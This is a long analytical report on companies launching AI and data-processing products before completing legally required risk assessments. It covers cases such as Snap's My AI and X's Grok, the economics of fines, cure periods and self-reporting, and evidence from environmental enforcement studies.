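# Launching AI systems first and assessing them later: what the evidence shows

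## What it means to launch first and assess later

In February 2023 Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, released a chatbot called My AI to its paying subscribers. UK law required Snap to write an assessment of the risks to users' personal data before the launch, and Snap's was dated three days before the release. That October the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, provisionally found the assessment inadequate. In November, seven months after opening the chatbot to every UK user, Snap sent the ICO a fifth version. The ICO accepted it and dropped the order it had proposed. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) covers only Snap's compliance "as of 22 November 2023", and the ICO never made a final ruling on the assessment Snap had at launch.

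Launching first and assessing later means giving a system to its intended users before finishing an assessment that a law, or the company's own promise, requires before launch. That assessment is a *pre-deployment evaluation*, which tests or otherwise assesses a system's risks early enough to change or stop the launch. *Retroactive compliance* means fulfilling a duty after launch that was due before it. Regulators have a similar practice, *remediation-first enforcement*, in which they ask for a fix, close the matter if it works, and penalise the company only if it fails. Some legislatures write a version of this into statute as a *cure period*, a set time in which a violator who has received notice can fix the breach and avoid penalties.

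When the ICO closed the Snap case, its director of regulatory risk, Stephen Almond, called it "a warning shot for industry". In the same announcement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), he told companies to assess and mitigate risks "before bringing products to market". A company could conclude from this that the ICO takes early assessment seriously, or that it will accept a good assessment almost nine months late.

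### Four forms that look alike from outside

The clearest case is a launch with no assessment at all. In March 2023 Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has around 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18, began using facial recognition to take canteen payments. It had not carried out a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA), the written risk assessment that EU and UK data law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. It also had not asked its data protection officer, the parents or the pupils for their views. It sent parents a slip to return if they objected, and until November it treated silence as consent, which the law does not allow. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, reprimanded the school (*Essex school reprimanded after using facial recognition technology for canteen payments*, 2024).

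A company can also leave a new product unassessed by defining the scope of its assessments to exclude it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest online platforms report on the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, read the social network X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok, the chatbot built into it. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X may still have assessed Grok in a separate report, which the law provides for before a major new function goes live. The European Commission is still investigating whether X made one, among other questions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

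Some assessments exist but are too thin to inform the decision to launch. A DPIA must describe the processing, weigh whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures against them. A company can fill in all of those headings without reasoning about any of them. The law firm Anthony Collins, in *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, describes the risk assessment in early versions of Snap's DPIA as a cursory table, with no explanation of why Snap rated a harm as likely or severe. According to Vergnolle, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" in one of its reports but still classed its spread as a "low risk item".

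Companies also produce thin assessments of established services, so lack of time before a launch does not fully explain them. In November 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok had inadequately assessed how its recommendation system can lead users into long runs of harmful videos, as Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* A month later, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission noted that the risk from scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Whether an assessment is thin is a matter of judgement, though, and regulators usually judge with hindsight. Their findings against Snap, TikTok and Meta were all preliminary, and the one against Snap never became final.

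Late publication is a different fault from late assessment. A developer may test a model properly, base the launch decision on the results, and publish the *system card* (its report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, also called a model card) weeks after releasing the model. Outsiders then lose the chance to check the decision while checking could still matter, and until the card appears they cannot tell whether the developer tested the model at all. With data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), they may never find out whether the developer did one. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data regulators, confirmed in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) that the law does not require anyone to publish them.

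Better records would help show whether an assessment was done late or only written up late. In March 2026 the Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), put an optional standard DPIA form out for consultation. According to the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment ('DPIA') Explainer* (2026), the form has fields for the planned launch date, the date of completion and the date on which a responsible official approved the assessment. It also records whether each safeguard is planned, partly in place or working in the live system. A regulator could use the form to check whether a safeguard was in place on launch day or only planned.

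Finally, some systems needed no assessment at launch because they were already running when the rule took effect. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, high-risk processing already under way needed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) if its risks had changed. Processing that a regulator had already checked was exempt if it continued unchanged. Similarly, a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-21, gave US federal agencies 365 days to document their safeguards for *high-impact AI*, meaning AI uses that serve as a principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety.

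This kind of transition differs from a cure period, which starts only after someone has broken the rule and been notified. Counting exempt systems as violations would make launching first and assessing later look more common than it is. But the exemption should not last long for a product that keeps changing. The Working Party lists new technology and new purposes for the data among the changes that can require a new DPIA, and many AI products go through both within a year.

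### What only an early assessment can do

An assessment before launch can change what the company launches. The company can still cancel, drop a feature, keep children out or wait for a safeguard, and nobody outside the company relies on the product yet. This is why the Working Party described the DPIA as a tool for helping decision-making. An assessment after launch can lead to repairs or even a withdrawal, but it can no longer inform the original decision to launch.

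Assessing a system before launch can also protect its first users, who are not always few or typical. Only subscribers had My AI between 1 March and 18 April 2023. About 35.5% of its daily users in those weeks were aged 13 to 17, according to figures Snap gave the ICO, compared with roughly 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in the UK. An assessment based on the average Snapchat user would have underestimated the share of teenagers among the chatbot's first users. At Chelmer Valley, a DPIA would probably have exposed the faulty consent slip, since the legal ground for collecting biometric data is one of the first things such an assessment covers. Writing the DPIA later could not restore the choice pupils had lost between March and November.

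Some harms can't be undone, and a risk report written after they occur can only help prevent more of them. When the European Commission opened its Grok case, partly over sexualised images of real people, it wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised, exposing citizens in the EU to serious harm".

Late assessments still protect people who join later, and they can draw on complaints and records of use that did not exist before launch. The Article 29 Working Party expected companies to keep revising their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) for this reason. But it also wrote that the need for later updates "is not a valid reason for postponing or not carrying out a DPIA".

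Many AI products have no single launch day. In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a system to successively larger groups of users, as Snap did when it went from subscribers to everyone in seven weeks. An assessment finished between two stages comes after some people have started using the product but before the rest get it. How much it protects the later group depends on whether the company has set a *release gate*, a condition fixed in advance that the system must meet before it goes to the next group. Without a gate, the staged rollout may only make the launch slower.

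### Approval, correction and the duties in between

Governments have two basic ways to control a risky product. Under approval before sale, the maker must persuade a regulator before selling the product, as with new medicines. Under correction after sale, the maker decides when to sell, and the regulator steps in with a recall, an order or a fine once it sees a problem. The two differ largely in who has to act, since a product stays off the market by default under approval and stays on it by default under correction.

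The main duties to assess AI fall between the two. They require a company to assess its system before launch, but the company usually doesn't need anyone's permission to launch it.

- Under EU and UK data protection law, a company judges its own risks in the DPIA and must consult the regulator only if a high risk remains after its safeguards. In the EU, the fine for failing to carry out a required DPIA can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
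- The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their risks every year, and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. In 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the services large enough for these rules, as Law360 reported in *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.
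- US federal agencies must test high-impact AI and complete an impact assessment before deploying it, and must stop any use that does not comply. The OMB memorandum exempts limited pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.
- The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) covers the developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and a system card can serve for this. In the EU, a code of practice under the AI Act expects more. It calls for a full risk-management process before a company releases a model that poses systemic risk, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.
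- Companies have also made promises of their own. Sixteen agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies for their most capable models, and four more joined later.

The promises vary in strength. The evaluation group METR compared the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain conditions for halting a deployment and nine say when or how often the company will run its evaluations, but only eight do both. A promise to stop if the tests go badly is a weak check on release if the company has not said when it will test.

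Under California's wording, a company can comply by publishing its summary at release, so readers cannot tell from the date whether the tests influenced the decision to release.

### The question, and what could answer it

Accepting late assessments might not make early ones rarer or worse. A company that expects help may go to the regulator sooner than one that expects a fine, and a regulator that settles cases quickly has time for more of them. But companies may instead learn that the deadline isn't strictly enforced and put off the assessment until someone asks for it.

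The answer could also differ between the company a regulator acts against and other companies. *Specific deterrence* is the effect of a sanction or warning on the firm that receives it, and *general deterrence* is the effect of a sanction on firms that only hear of it. Snap wrote a far more detailed assessment after the ICO threatened an order, so the pressure had some effect on Snap. Whether other companies then did their assessments before launch is a separate and more important question, because most companies never receive a notice.

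Economic theory can show when a company that expects leniency would skip an early assessment, given the likely penalty, the chance of detection and the harm at stake, but not whether AI companies are in that position. The best evidence on cause and effect comes from other industries, where researchers can follow many firms before and after an inspection or a fine. But those firms often face the same inspector year after year, while a software company may launch a given product only once.

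Enforcement records show how often regulators accept a late fix, but they include only the cases regulators noticed and cannot show what the same companies would have done under a stricter regime. Data on frontier models can show whether testing periods are getting shorter or system cards are arriving later. Competition between developers would produce the same trend, so the trend alone does not prove that regulators are responsible. Case reports give the order of events and sometimes a company's reasons, but they offer nothing to compare those events with. Evidence from live use helps answer the related question of how much an early assessment could have found.

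It is harder to show that early assessments have become rarer than to show that they have become worse. An investigator can read a thin assessment and say what it lacks, but measuring a decline in number requires knowing how many launches had an early assessment, and companies may keep their DPIAs private. Sound assessments, and the launches they stopped, are mostly not visible to the public.

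## The economics of assessing before or after launch

A company that expects leniency has a reason to skip an early assessment only if skipping saves it money. In the standard economic account of law-breaking, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, a firm complies if complying costs no more than the expected fine, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it (see Heyes's 2000 survey of the theory, *Implementing Environmental Regulation*). A company that stops to assess its product before launch also loses time, which gives it a further reason to skip the assessment.

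### The firm's choice

Let c be the cost of the assessment and D the cost of the delay it causes, mostly from lost sales and market share lost to rivals. Let p be the chance that a regulator catches a firm that launched without an assessment, and F the fine. A firm that is caught must also do the assessment it skipped. Let L be the extra loss the firm can expect from launching without an assessment, whether or not a regulator catches it, for instance from lawsuits or users who leave.

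A firm that assesses first pays c + D. A firm that launches first pays for the assessment and the fine only if the regulator catches it, so its expected cost is p(c + F) + L. Assessing first is at least as cheap when

c + D ≤ p(c + F) + L.

Subtract L and pc from both sides, divide by p, and the smallest fine that makes assessing first pay is

F = [(1 − p)c + D − L] / p.

The bracketed term is the firm's gain, before any fine, from launching first. The firm avoids the delay and probably the assessment, but it takes on L. Dividing by p compensates for the violators who never pay a fine.

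The table uses invented numbers, in millions of euros. The starting case has c = 1, D = 10, L = 2 and p = 0.2, and each later row changes one of these values.

| Invented case | Smallest sufficient fine |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 44 |
| The regulator catches half of all violators (p = 0.5) | 17 |
| The assessment costs nothing (c = 0) | 40 |
| The delay costs half as much (D = 5) | 19 |
| The firm's own expected losses are higher (L = 6) | 24 |

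Making the assessment free hardly helps, because launching first mainly saves the firm time. A standard form, like the one the European Data Protection Board has drafted, mainly lowers the cost of the assessment (c). Doing the assessment while engineers are still building the product reduces the delay (D), which matters far more here.

In practice, fines are capped. The EU limit for a missing data protection impact assessment is €10 million or 2% of turnover, so a regulator could impose the €44 million fine only on a company with a turnover of at least €2.2 billion. If the cap is €10 million, the regulator would have to catch 82% of violators to get the same result. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns. Heyes cites evidence that some large American companies put their most environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets, so that a regulator could collect little of a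 large penalty.

This calculation includes harm to users only when it adds to the firm's own loss, L. A fine only transfers money, so society as a whole gains from assessing first when H, the harm to other people that this would prevent, is larger than the bracket, which is 8.8 million in the starting case. A regulator could make the firm's choice match society's by setting the fine at H/p. If assessing first would prevent only 3 million of harm, that fine is 15 million and the firm launches first, which is the better outcome on these numbers. But D is the firm's own estimate of the cost of delay, and it includes some sales that would go to a rival and so wouldn't be lost to society. Using the firm's D therefore biases the calculation towards launching too early.

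### What a cure period changes

A guaranteed cure period sets F to zero for any firm that fixes the breach in time. Launching first then costs pc + L, or 2.2 million in the starting case, against 11 million for assessing first. Even if the regulator caught every violator, launching first would cost only 3 million, because a caught firm only has to do the assessment it already owed. Only a higher L could then make the firm assess first, and L would have to rise from 2 million to 10.8 million, or to 10 million under perfect detection.

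Some cures cost the firm more than writing the missing document, which costs only c. If the late assessment uncovers a fault, the firm may have to rebuild a live product or delete data it has already collected. The prospect of that expense deters in the same way as a fine, but only if the regulator insists on changes to the product.

Under remediation-first enforcement, the regulator can still impose a fine, so the firm can't be sure of avoiding one. If it expects the regulator to waive the fine in three cases out of four, the nominal fine would have to be 176 million instead of 44 million to deter the firm. A discretionary policy therefore deters more than a guaranteed right to cure, but it deters less each time firms see the regulator settle a case without a penalty.

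### Where the calculation is too simple

A firm can also do a thin assessment instead of a proper one or none. Suppose this costs 0.2 million, causes no delay and halves the chance of getting caught, because the firm has a document to show any official who asks for one. At the fine of 44 million, launching with the thin assessment costs the firm 6.7 million on average, compared with 11 million for a proper assessment. The fine would have to reach 87 million before the proper assessment was no more expensive. Heyes explains a related principle from enforcement theory, *marginal deterrence*, which holds that once a firm has decided to break a rule, how far it goes depends on how steeply the penalty rises with the seriousness of the breach. A regulator that checks only whether an assessment exists may increase the number of assessments but lower their quality.

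Reputational damage adds to L only if people hear about the missing assessment, so a regulator can raise L by publicising a case, even if it imposes no fine.

The calculation also leaves out what the firm's staff think is right. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of deterrence in environmental regulation, points out that managers may want to obey the law or cooperate with regulators for its own sake, and that threats of punishment can weaken this motive, particularly when the sums are small. A small fine could then lead to less compliance than no fine, a result the formula above can never produce. Heyes also cites the argument that people are more likely to obey a rule when those around them obey it. If so, when a regulator accepts a late assessment from a prominent company, other firms could become less willing to comply, even if they have no particular view of their own chances of being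 caught.

The law is often unclear, so a company may not know whether its product counts as high-risk or how much analysis is enough. Firms respond to this uncertainty in different ways. Where inspectors sometimes penalise innocent firms by mistake, those that can comply cheaply may do more than the rule requires, to be safe. Others may interpret the rule generously and hire lawyers if the regulator disagrees. Heyes describes models in which a firm can spend money contesting a penalty, and in some of them a higher fine leads to more violations because it makes fighting the regulator more worthwhile.

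### Lawsuits and safety rules

If firms expected to pay enough for the harm they cause, they would assess their systems without a rule requiring it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) set out four considerations that determine how far a society can rely on liability instead of regulation. They are whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay in full for the harm it does, whether its victims might never sue, and what liability and regulation each cost to run.

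A developer usually knows more about a new AI product than a regulator does, which favours leaving the decision to the developer and letting courts deal with any harm. But developers may escape lawsuits, which favours rules. Many of the harms are small losses spread over many people, or injuries that a victim could hardly trace to a particular model. A young company might also lack the money to pay for serious harm. Shavell concluded that society should directly constrain activities that involve significant hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he showed that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and liability weakens when firms may escape suit or be unable to pay.

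A duty to assess before launch fits that conclusion well. The regulator does not have to know how risky the product is, because the firm has to find out and write it down, and a court can later use that record to see what the firm knew. But if a cure period removes the fine, the pressure to assess early comes from L again, and the rule was needed because L is often too small.

### Lighter penalties for firms that report themselves

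Leniency need not weaken deterrence if firms receive it only for reporting themselves. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how large the reduction in the sanction should be. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds to have committed a harmful act. A person who confesses pays ps for certain. This equals the average sanction for keeping quiet, so the reduction gives nobody a new reason to commit the act. The authority also saves money because it does not have to examine people who confess, and people who dislike risk benefit from knowing what they will pay.

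In the starting case, a firm that launches without an assessment and doesn't report itself expects to pay 0.2 × 44 = 8.8 million in fines. A firm that reports itself must always do the assessment, while a silent firm must do it only if caught, so the fine that makes the two options cost the same is slightly lower, at 8 million. Launching and reporting then costs 1 + 8 + 2 = 11 million, the same as assessing first. The reporting firm gets more than four-fifths off its fine but still gains nothing by launching before the assessment. If the regulator also waived the 8 million, launching first and reporting would cost 3 million.

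Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount for confessing should be large when the police have little evidence and small when they have plenty. A regulator that has sent a notice of violation already has its evidence. On this theory, the firm should then get only a small discount, but a cure period gives it a full one.

There is still a good case for reducing penalties for firms that report their violations early. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual discounts were often too small to persuade firms to come forward, and they noted that a prompt report of a toxic spill can help people limit the damage. Heyes describes a similar model in which pollution-control equipment sometimes breaks down, and if the penalty is too harsh, firms hide the breakdown and leave the equipment broken. An AI company that discovers a fault in a released product has the same choice between reporting it and hiding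 it. The theory has limits, because some firms don't know they have broken a rule and others know they are unlikely to be caught.

Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, are much more sceptical of discounts for self-reporting. They assume that enforcement is too weak to deter misconduct, which remains profitable even after fines. In their model, a company designs its manager's pay to maximise profit, and the manager divides effort between a beneficial activity and a harmful one. A deep discount makes the harmful activity more profitable. The company may then do more of it before reporting it, and total harm can rise even though each episode ends sooner. Fining the manager personally may not solve the problem, because the company can give the manager a larger share of the profits or cover the fine.

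The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because Kaplow and Shavell choose a discount that leaves the expected penalty unchanged, while Admati and colleagues look at discounts that lower it. Some recent American policies lower the expected penalty too. In May 2025 the head of the Justice Department's criminal division promised no charges for companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and put things right. Admati and colleagues add that federal prosecutors in New York have since offered similar terms to companies that report fraud, even where whistleblowers or the press had already exposed it. Offering leniency after exposure is hard to reconcile with Kaplow and Shavell's point about evidence.

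### Leniency backed by a threat

Regulators often deal with the same firms for years, so they can use leniency now to get compliance later. Winston Harrington developed this idea in 1988 to explain why most American firms complied with pollution rules most of the time, even though officials rarely fined violators and the fines were small. Heyes reports that in Connecticut, a typical state, officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties averaging $221 in 21 cases.

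Under Harrington's scheme, the regulator sorts firms into a good group and a bad group according to their last inspection. If a firm in the good group violates, the regulator moves it to the bad group without a fine. Another violation there brings the maximum fine, while passing an inspection returns the firm to the good group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that complying costs 6 a year, the largest legal fine is 4, and inspectors visit every year. If the regulator fined every violation, no firm would comply, because the fine is less than the cost of complying. Under Harrington's scheme, a firm that violates one year and complies the next pays nothing the first year and 6 the second, an average of 3 a year. If it violated every year, it would pay 4 a year once it was in the bad group. So it complies every second year, and the regulator never collects a fine.

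For a regulator with weak powers, a firm that complies in half of all years is much better than one that never complies. But the firm still violates in the other years, and its first violation always goes unpunished. A factory that pollutes in alternate years does roughly half the damage. An AI company may launch its main product only once, and its most important launch is over by the time it is put in the bad group. The threat works better on a company that expects to release a new model every few months.

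Harrington's result also depends heavily on assuming that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, as Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*. When Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the scheme on laboratory volunteers in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts.

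A regulator can also overlook a firm's violations in one activity in return for compliance in another, as Heyes and Rickman argued in *Regulatory Dealing* (1999). Suppose a firm has two plants, complying costs 15 at each, and the largest fine is 10 per plant. The firm will violate at both and pay 20. If the regulator offers to ignore one plant in return for compliance at the other, the firm accepts, because 15 is less than 20. The offer backfires if complying costs the firm less than 10 at each plant, because it would otherwise have complied at both. A data regulator that overlooked one late assessment in return for a punctual one on the next product would run the same risk, since it rarely knows what delay costs a company.

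The best-known defence of gentle enforcement is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. They describe enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion and advice at the wide base. If these fail, the regulator moves up through warnings and fines to the power to close a business down. They argue that many firms want to do the right thing, and that treating them as criminals from the start wastes their goodwill and the regulator's money. Firms that comply only out of self-interest will cooperate too, if they believe the regulator will escalate. Without the severe penalties at the top, those firms would have little reason to respond to persuasion.

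*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) gives a formal version of the argument in a study of how the US Environmental Protection Agency enforces air-pollution law. A regulator that dislikes imposing fines can first give plants a chance to repair a violation, while the threat of high fines later gives them a reason to invest in the repair. In the paper's simple example, a plant that has invested never pays a fine, even if its repair fails, and the regulator gets the same investment as it would by fining every violation.

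In that example, violations happen by chance. A valve sticks, and the plant gains nothing from the leak, so forgiving a plant's first violation can't encourage more leaks. Launching an AI system before assessing it is different, because somebody usually decides to do it and the firm profits from the time saved.

The same distinction determines how far the most direct defence of warnings applies. In standard enforcement models, warnings play no role in motivating compliance, as Delcianna Winders observes in an abstract quoted in Public Citizen's *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law?* Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, found a role for them when a regulator has a fixed budget for prosecutions. While there are few violators, the regulator can pursue each one properly, and firms take the threat seriously. If too many firms violate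 at once, it has less to spend on each prosecution, penalties fall below the cost of complying, and from then on every firm violates.

In one example, 1,000 firms all try to comply, but each has a 0.8% chance of failing by mistake. The regulator loses control if more than ten fail in the same period, and the chance of that is 18%. If the regulator instead warns violators first and prosecutes only those that still don't comply, a firm has to fail twice before it uses any of the prosecution budget, and the chance of losing control falls to practically zero. For a small data regulator facing thousands of companies, this is a serious argument for not prosecuting every violator.

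Nyborg and Telle also conclude that no firm will exploit the system by waiting to be warned before it complies. This follows from their assumptions that the regulator audits every firm in every period, and that the extra cost of proving late compliance is more than a firm saves by delaying. In the launch example, even if detection were certain, the firm would prefer to assess first only if proof cost more than 8 million, and sending a regulator a finished document costs far less.

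Forgiving a firm is easier to defend when it made a mistake than when it chose to launch before assessing its system. A legislature could apply this distinction to a cure period, the time a firm has to fix a violation before being penalized. Firms could use the period to correct flaws in an assessment they finished before launch, but not to do one they had skipped. The drawback is that firms would have more reason to do a cursory assessment before launch, since even that would give them the right to a cure.

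### Learning by waiting and learning by release

All of this assumes that an assessment before launch can find the harm. David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described why it might not. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that it is hard to change. This *Collingridge dilemma* supports both sides of the argument about launching first. If products become hard to change after launch, a company should assess them beforehand, but that assessment may find very little.

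*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this choice for a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to go back. As years pass without a disaster, people can reasonably become more confident that none is coming. In an illustrative example that starts with a 20% risk, the probability falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and about 8% after twenty. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years in one version of the example and almost 60 in another.

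In the example, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster. More capable technology does more damage when misused, so if the potential damage is large, faster progress is a reason to wait longer. If the damage would be small compared with the benefits, faster progress favours quicker adoption. Private firms adopt too soon whether the technology improves quickly or slowly, because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

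Waiting is so valuable in their model because people learn about the risk without facing extra danger. They assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread use. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that early adoption might also teach something, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. Their model also covers decades and whole industries, so it offers little guidance on whether one company should delay one product by six weeks.

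If harms come to light only when people use a product, delaying the launch only delays their discovery. Suppose that in the launch example, an unassessed launch would do 20 million of harm in all. In the starting case, an early assessment has to prevent at least 8.8 million of that harm, or 44%, to be worth its cost. If testing could prevent only 30%, releasing the product first would be better for society, at least if the firm's estimate of D is honest.

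The case for learning by release is strongest when the company can withdraw the product easily, the first users are few, and harm shows up quickly. It is weak for irreversible harms, such as the release of someone's private data. Society also learns from a release only if the company shares what it finds, and a cure period can discourage companies from coming forward. In the starting case with no fine, a company that reports its own missing assessment has to spend 1 million on doing it. A company that says nothing spends that only if the regulator catches it, or 0.2 million on average. The company therefore does better to keep quiet unless reporting also reduces its losses from lawsuits or departing users.

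## What studies of fines, warnings and inspections found in other industries

Most of the useful evidence on how strongly firms respond to penalties comes from factories. American environmental agencies record violations, inspections and fines for each plant, so researchers can compare what a plant did before and after it, or a neighbour, paid a fine. Regulators target the worst offenders, so the plants with the most fines also tend to have the most violations. A simple comparison between plants therefore makes enforcement look useless or even harmful.

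### Fines and formal notices at paper mills

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in the United States. The mills had to report their water pollution every month, and 23 state and federal authorities policed them. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills committed 423 violations, and the authorities imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

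In the year after a fine, the violation rate across the whole state was about two-thirds lower than it would otherwise have been. Shimshack and Ward calculated this by first estimating each mill's chance of violating from its size, its past emissions, local conditions and recent enforcement in its state. For every fine, they then recalculated the state's violation rate without it, and averaged the differences. A much cruder comparison of years that followed a fine with other years gives a drop of 62%.

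Nearly all of the fall in violations came from general deterrence. The response shared by every mill in the state cut violations by 64%. Including the fined mill's own extra response raised that only to 67%, and the extra response was too small to distinguish from zero. In the second year the statewide effect shrank to about 27%, but that estimate is so imprecise that the effect may have disappeared. A fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about another 1%.

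The authorities also took 44 formal actions that cost the mills no money, mostly administrative orders, notices of noncompliance and consent orders. These are the closest match in the study to a data regulator's warning or reprimand. Shimshack and Ward found that they had no effect, either on the mills that received them or on others. With only 44 cases, they could have missed a small effect, but their estimates rule out a large one. On the scale of their statistical model, a fine lowered violations across the state by 0.51, while the 95% range for a formal action runs from a fall of about 0.03 to a rise of about 0.13.

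This evidence alone is not enough to dismiss warnings. Shimshack and Ward left out telephone calls and other informal contact, which may work differently. They also mention an earlier study of air pollution at steel mills, by Wayne Gray and Mary Deily, in which plants complied more after enforcement that included non-monetary actions. But Gray and Deily did not include fines in their analysis, so fines in the same places may have caused some of the apparent effect of notices.

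The main weakness of the paper-mill study is that it rests on 24 fines, which came from only eight of the 23 authorities and were not assigned at random. An authority is likely to impose a fine after a bad spell, and bad spells often end by themselves. Shimshack and Ward respond that bad spells in their data faded within about three months, whereas fines came more than five months after the violation on average. This is a fair reply, but an authority that starts fining mills may also be getting stricter in other ways, and the mills could be responding to those.

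Shimshack and Ward propose that a mill expects more punishment after it sees a neighbour fined and less after it sees violations go unpunished. Their study measured how mills respond to fines but did not directly test how they respond to leniency. If firms also learn from leniency, each late assessment that a regulator accepts without a penalty would make other firms a little less careful.

### Keeping the heavy penalties for repeat offenders

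A regulator that forgives a first violation can still threaten to punish the next one. Blundell and colleagues estimated the effect of that threat in American air-pollution enforcement, using 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classifies each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a high-priority violator. Average fines are about 13 times higher for high-priority violators than for regular ones, and a plant can leave the high-priority group only by resolving every outstanding violation.

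No one had run this system without escalating penalties, so the researchers simulated that case. They first estimated from the records how likely a plant in each group was to face an inspection, a new violation or a fine. Then they worked out what costs would explain the plants' behaviour. If a plant buys pollution controls soon after it enters the high-priority group, for example, the extra scrutiny must be expensive for it compared with the equipment. Finally, they changed the fines and calculated when plants with those costs would invest.

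| Simulated outcome | Existing system | Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | Same fine for all violators, pollution damage unchanged | Fines doubled for high-priority violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in compliance | 95.1% | 66.7% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| High-priority violators | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Average fine per plant per quarter | $320 | $320 | $1,980 | $360 |
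| Pollution damage per plant per quarter | $1.53 million | $4.04 million | $1.53 million | $1.48 million |

Blundell and colleagues report that pollution damage would rise by 164% under constant fines, because many plants would stop fixing their problems once persistent violators paid no more than anyone else. The total amount of fines would stay the same but fall on almost seven times as many violators. The average violator's fine would therefore drop from roughly $6,500 a quarter to less than $1,000, which would weaken the incentive further. Preventing any extra pollution with a uniform fine would require average fines to rise by 519%.

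Both figures are fairly uncertain model predictions. The 90% range for the average fine in the third column is $1,465 to $6,750, so the increase could be from about 360% to 2,000%. The simulations also remove the other burdens of high-priority status, so they measure more than the effect of escalating fines. The researchers did not observe investment directly and inferred it mostly from official notes that a plant had resolved a violation. When they checked these inferences against Texas records, only 45% matched a new pollution-control device within four quarters. They also had to assume that plants correctly anticipate what the regulator will do.

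The result is encouraging for remediation-first enforcement only if the regulator does go on to impose penalties. If it asks for a fix each time and never penalizes, its policy is closer to the uniform fines in the simulation, with the fine set at or near zero.

In June 2012 the EPA reviewed Florida's environmental agency and found its penalties for high-priority violations inadequate. The state then became tougher on high-priority violators but treated other violators much as before. Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*, compared manufacturing plants in Florida with plants in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina, before and after the review. Noncompliance fell by 30.6% among plants that had been high-priority violators and by 43.1% among those with only ordinary violations. Penalties for the second group had not clearly increased, so the most likely explanation is that these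 plants wanted to avoid becoming high-priority violators.

Across all Florida plants, compliance rose by only 0.4 percentage points, because most already complied. The estimate was 2.2 points when Blundell compared them with plants matched by industry, age and local conditions. The increase in penalties is doubtful because it was not statistically significant relative to other states, and larger penalties began to appear only in 2014, when compliance had already improved. Plants may have anticipated them, since closer monitoring of high-priority violators began in 2013. If so, it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to fines.

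There is also a case against being too gentle with first offenders. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, studied 1,001 large industrial plants under the Clean Water Act between 2000 and 2006. They classed the roughly one-fifth of plants with four or more months of serious violation as frequent violators. Regulators fined these plants an average of $3,076 per violation, compared with $498 for the rest. Shimshack and Ward used the fines that other plants in the same state had paid over the previous year to estimate how each group responded to a stricter regulator.

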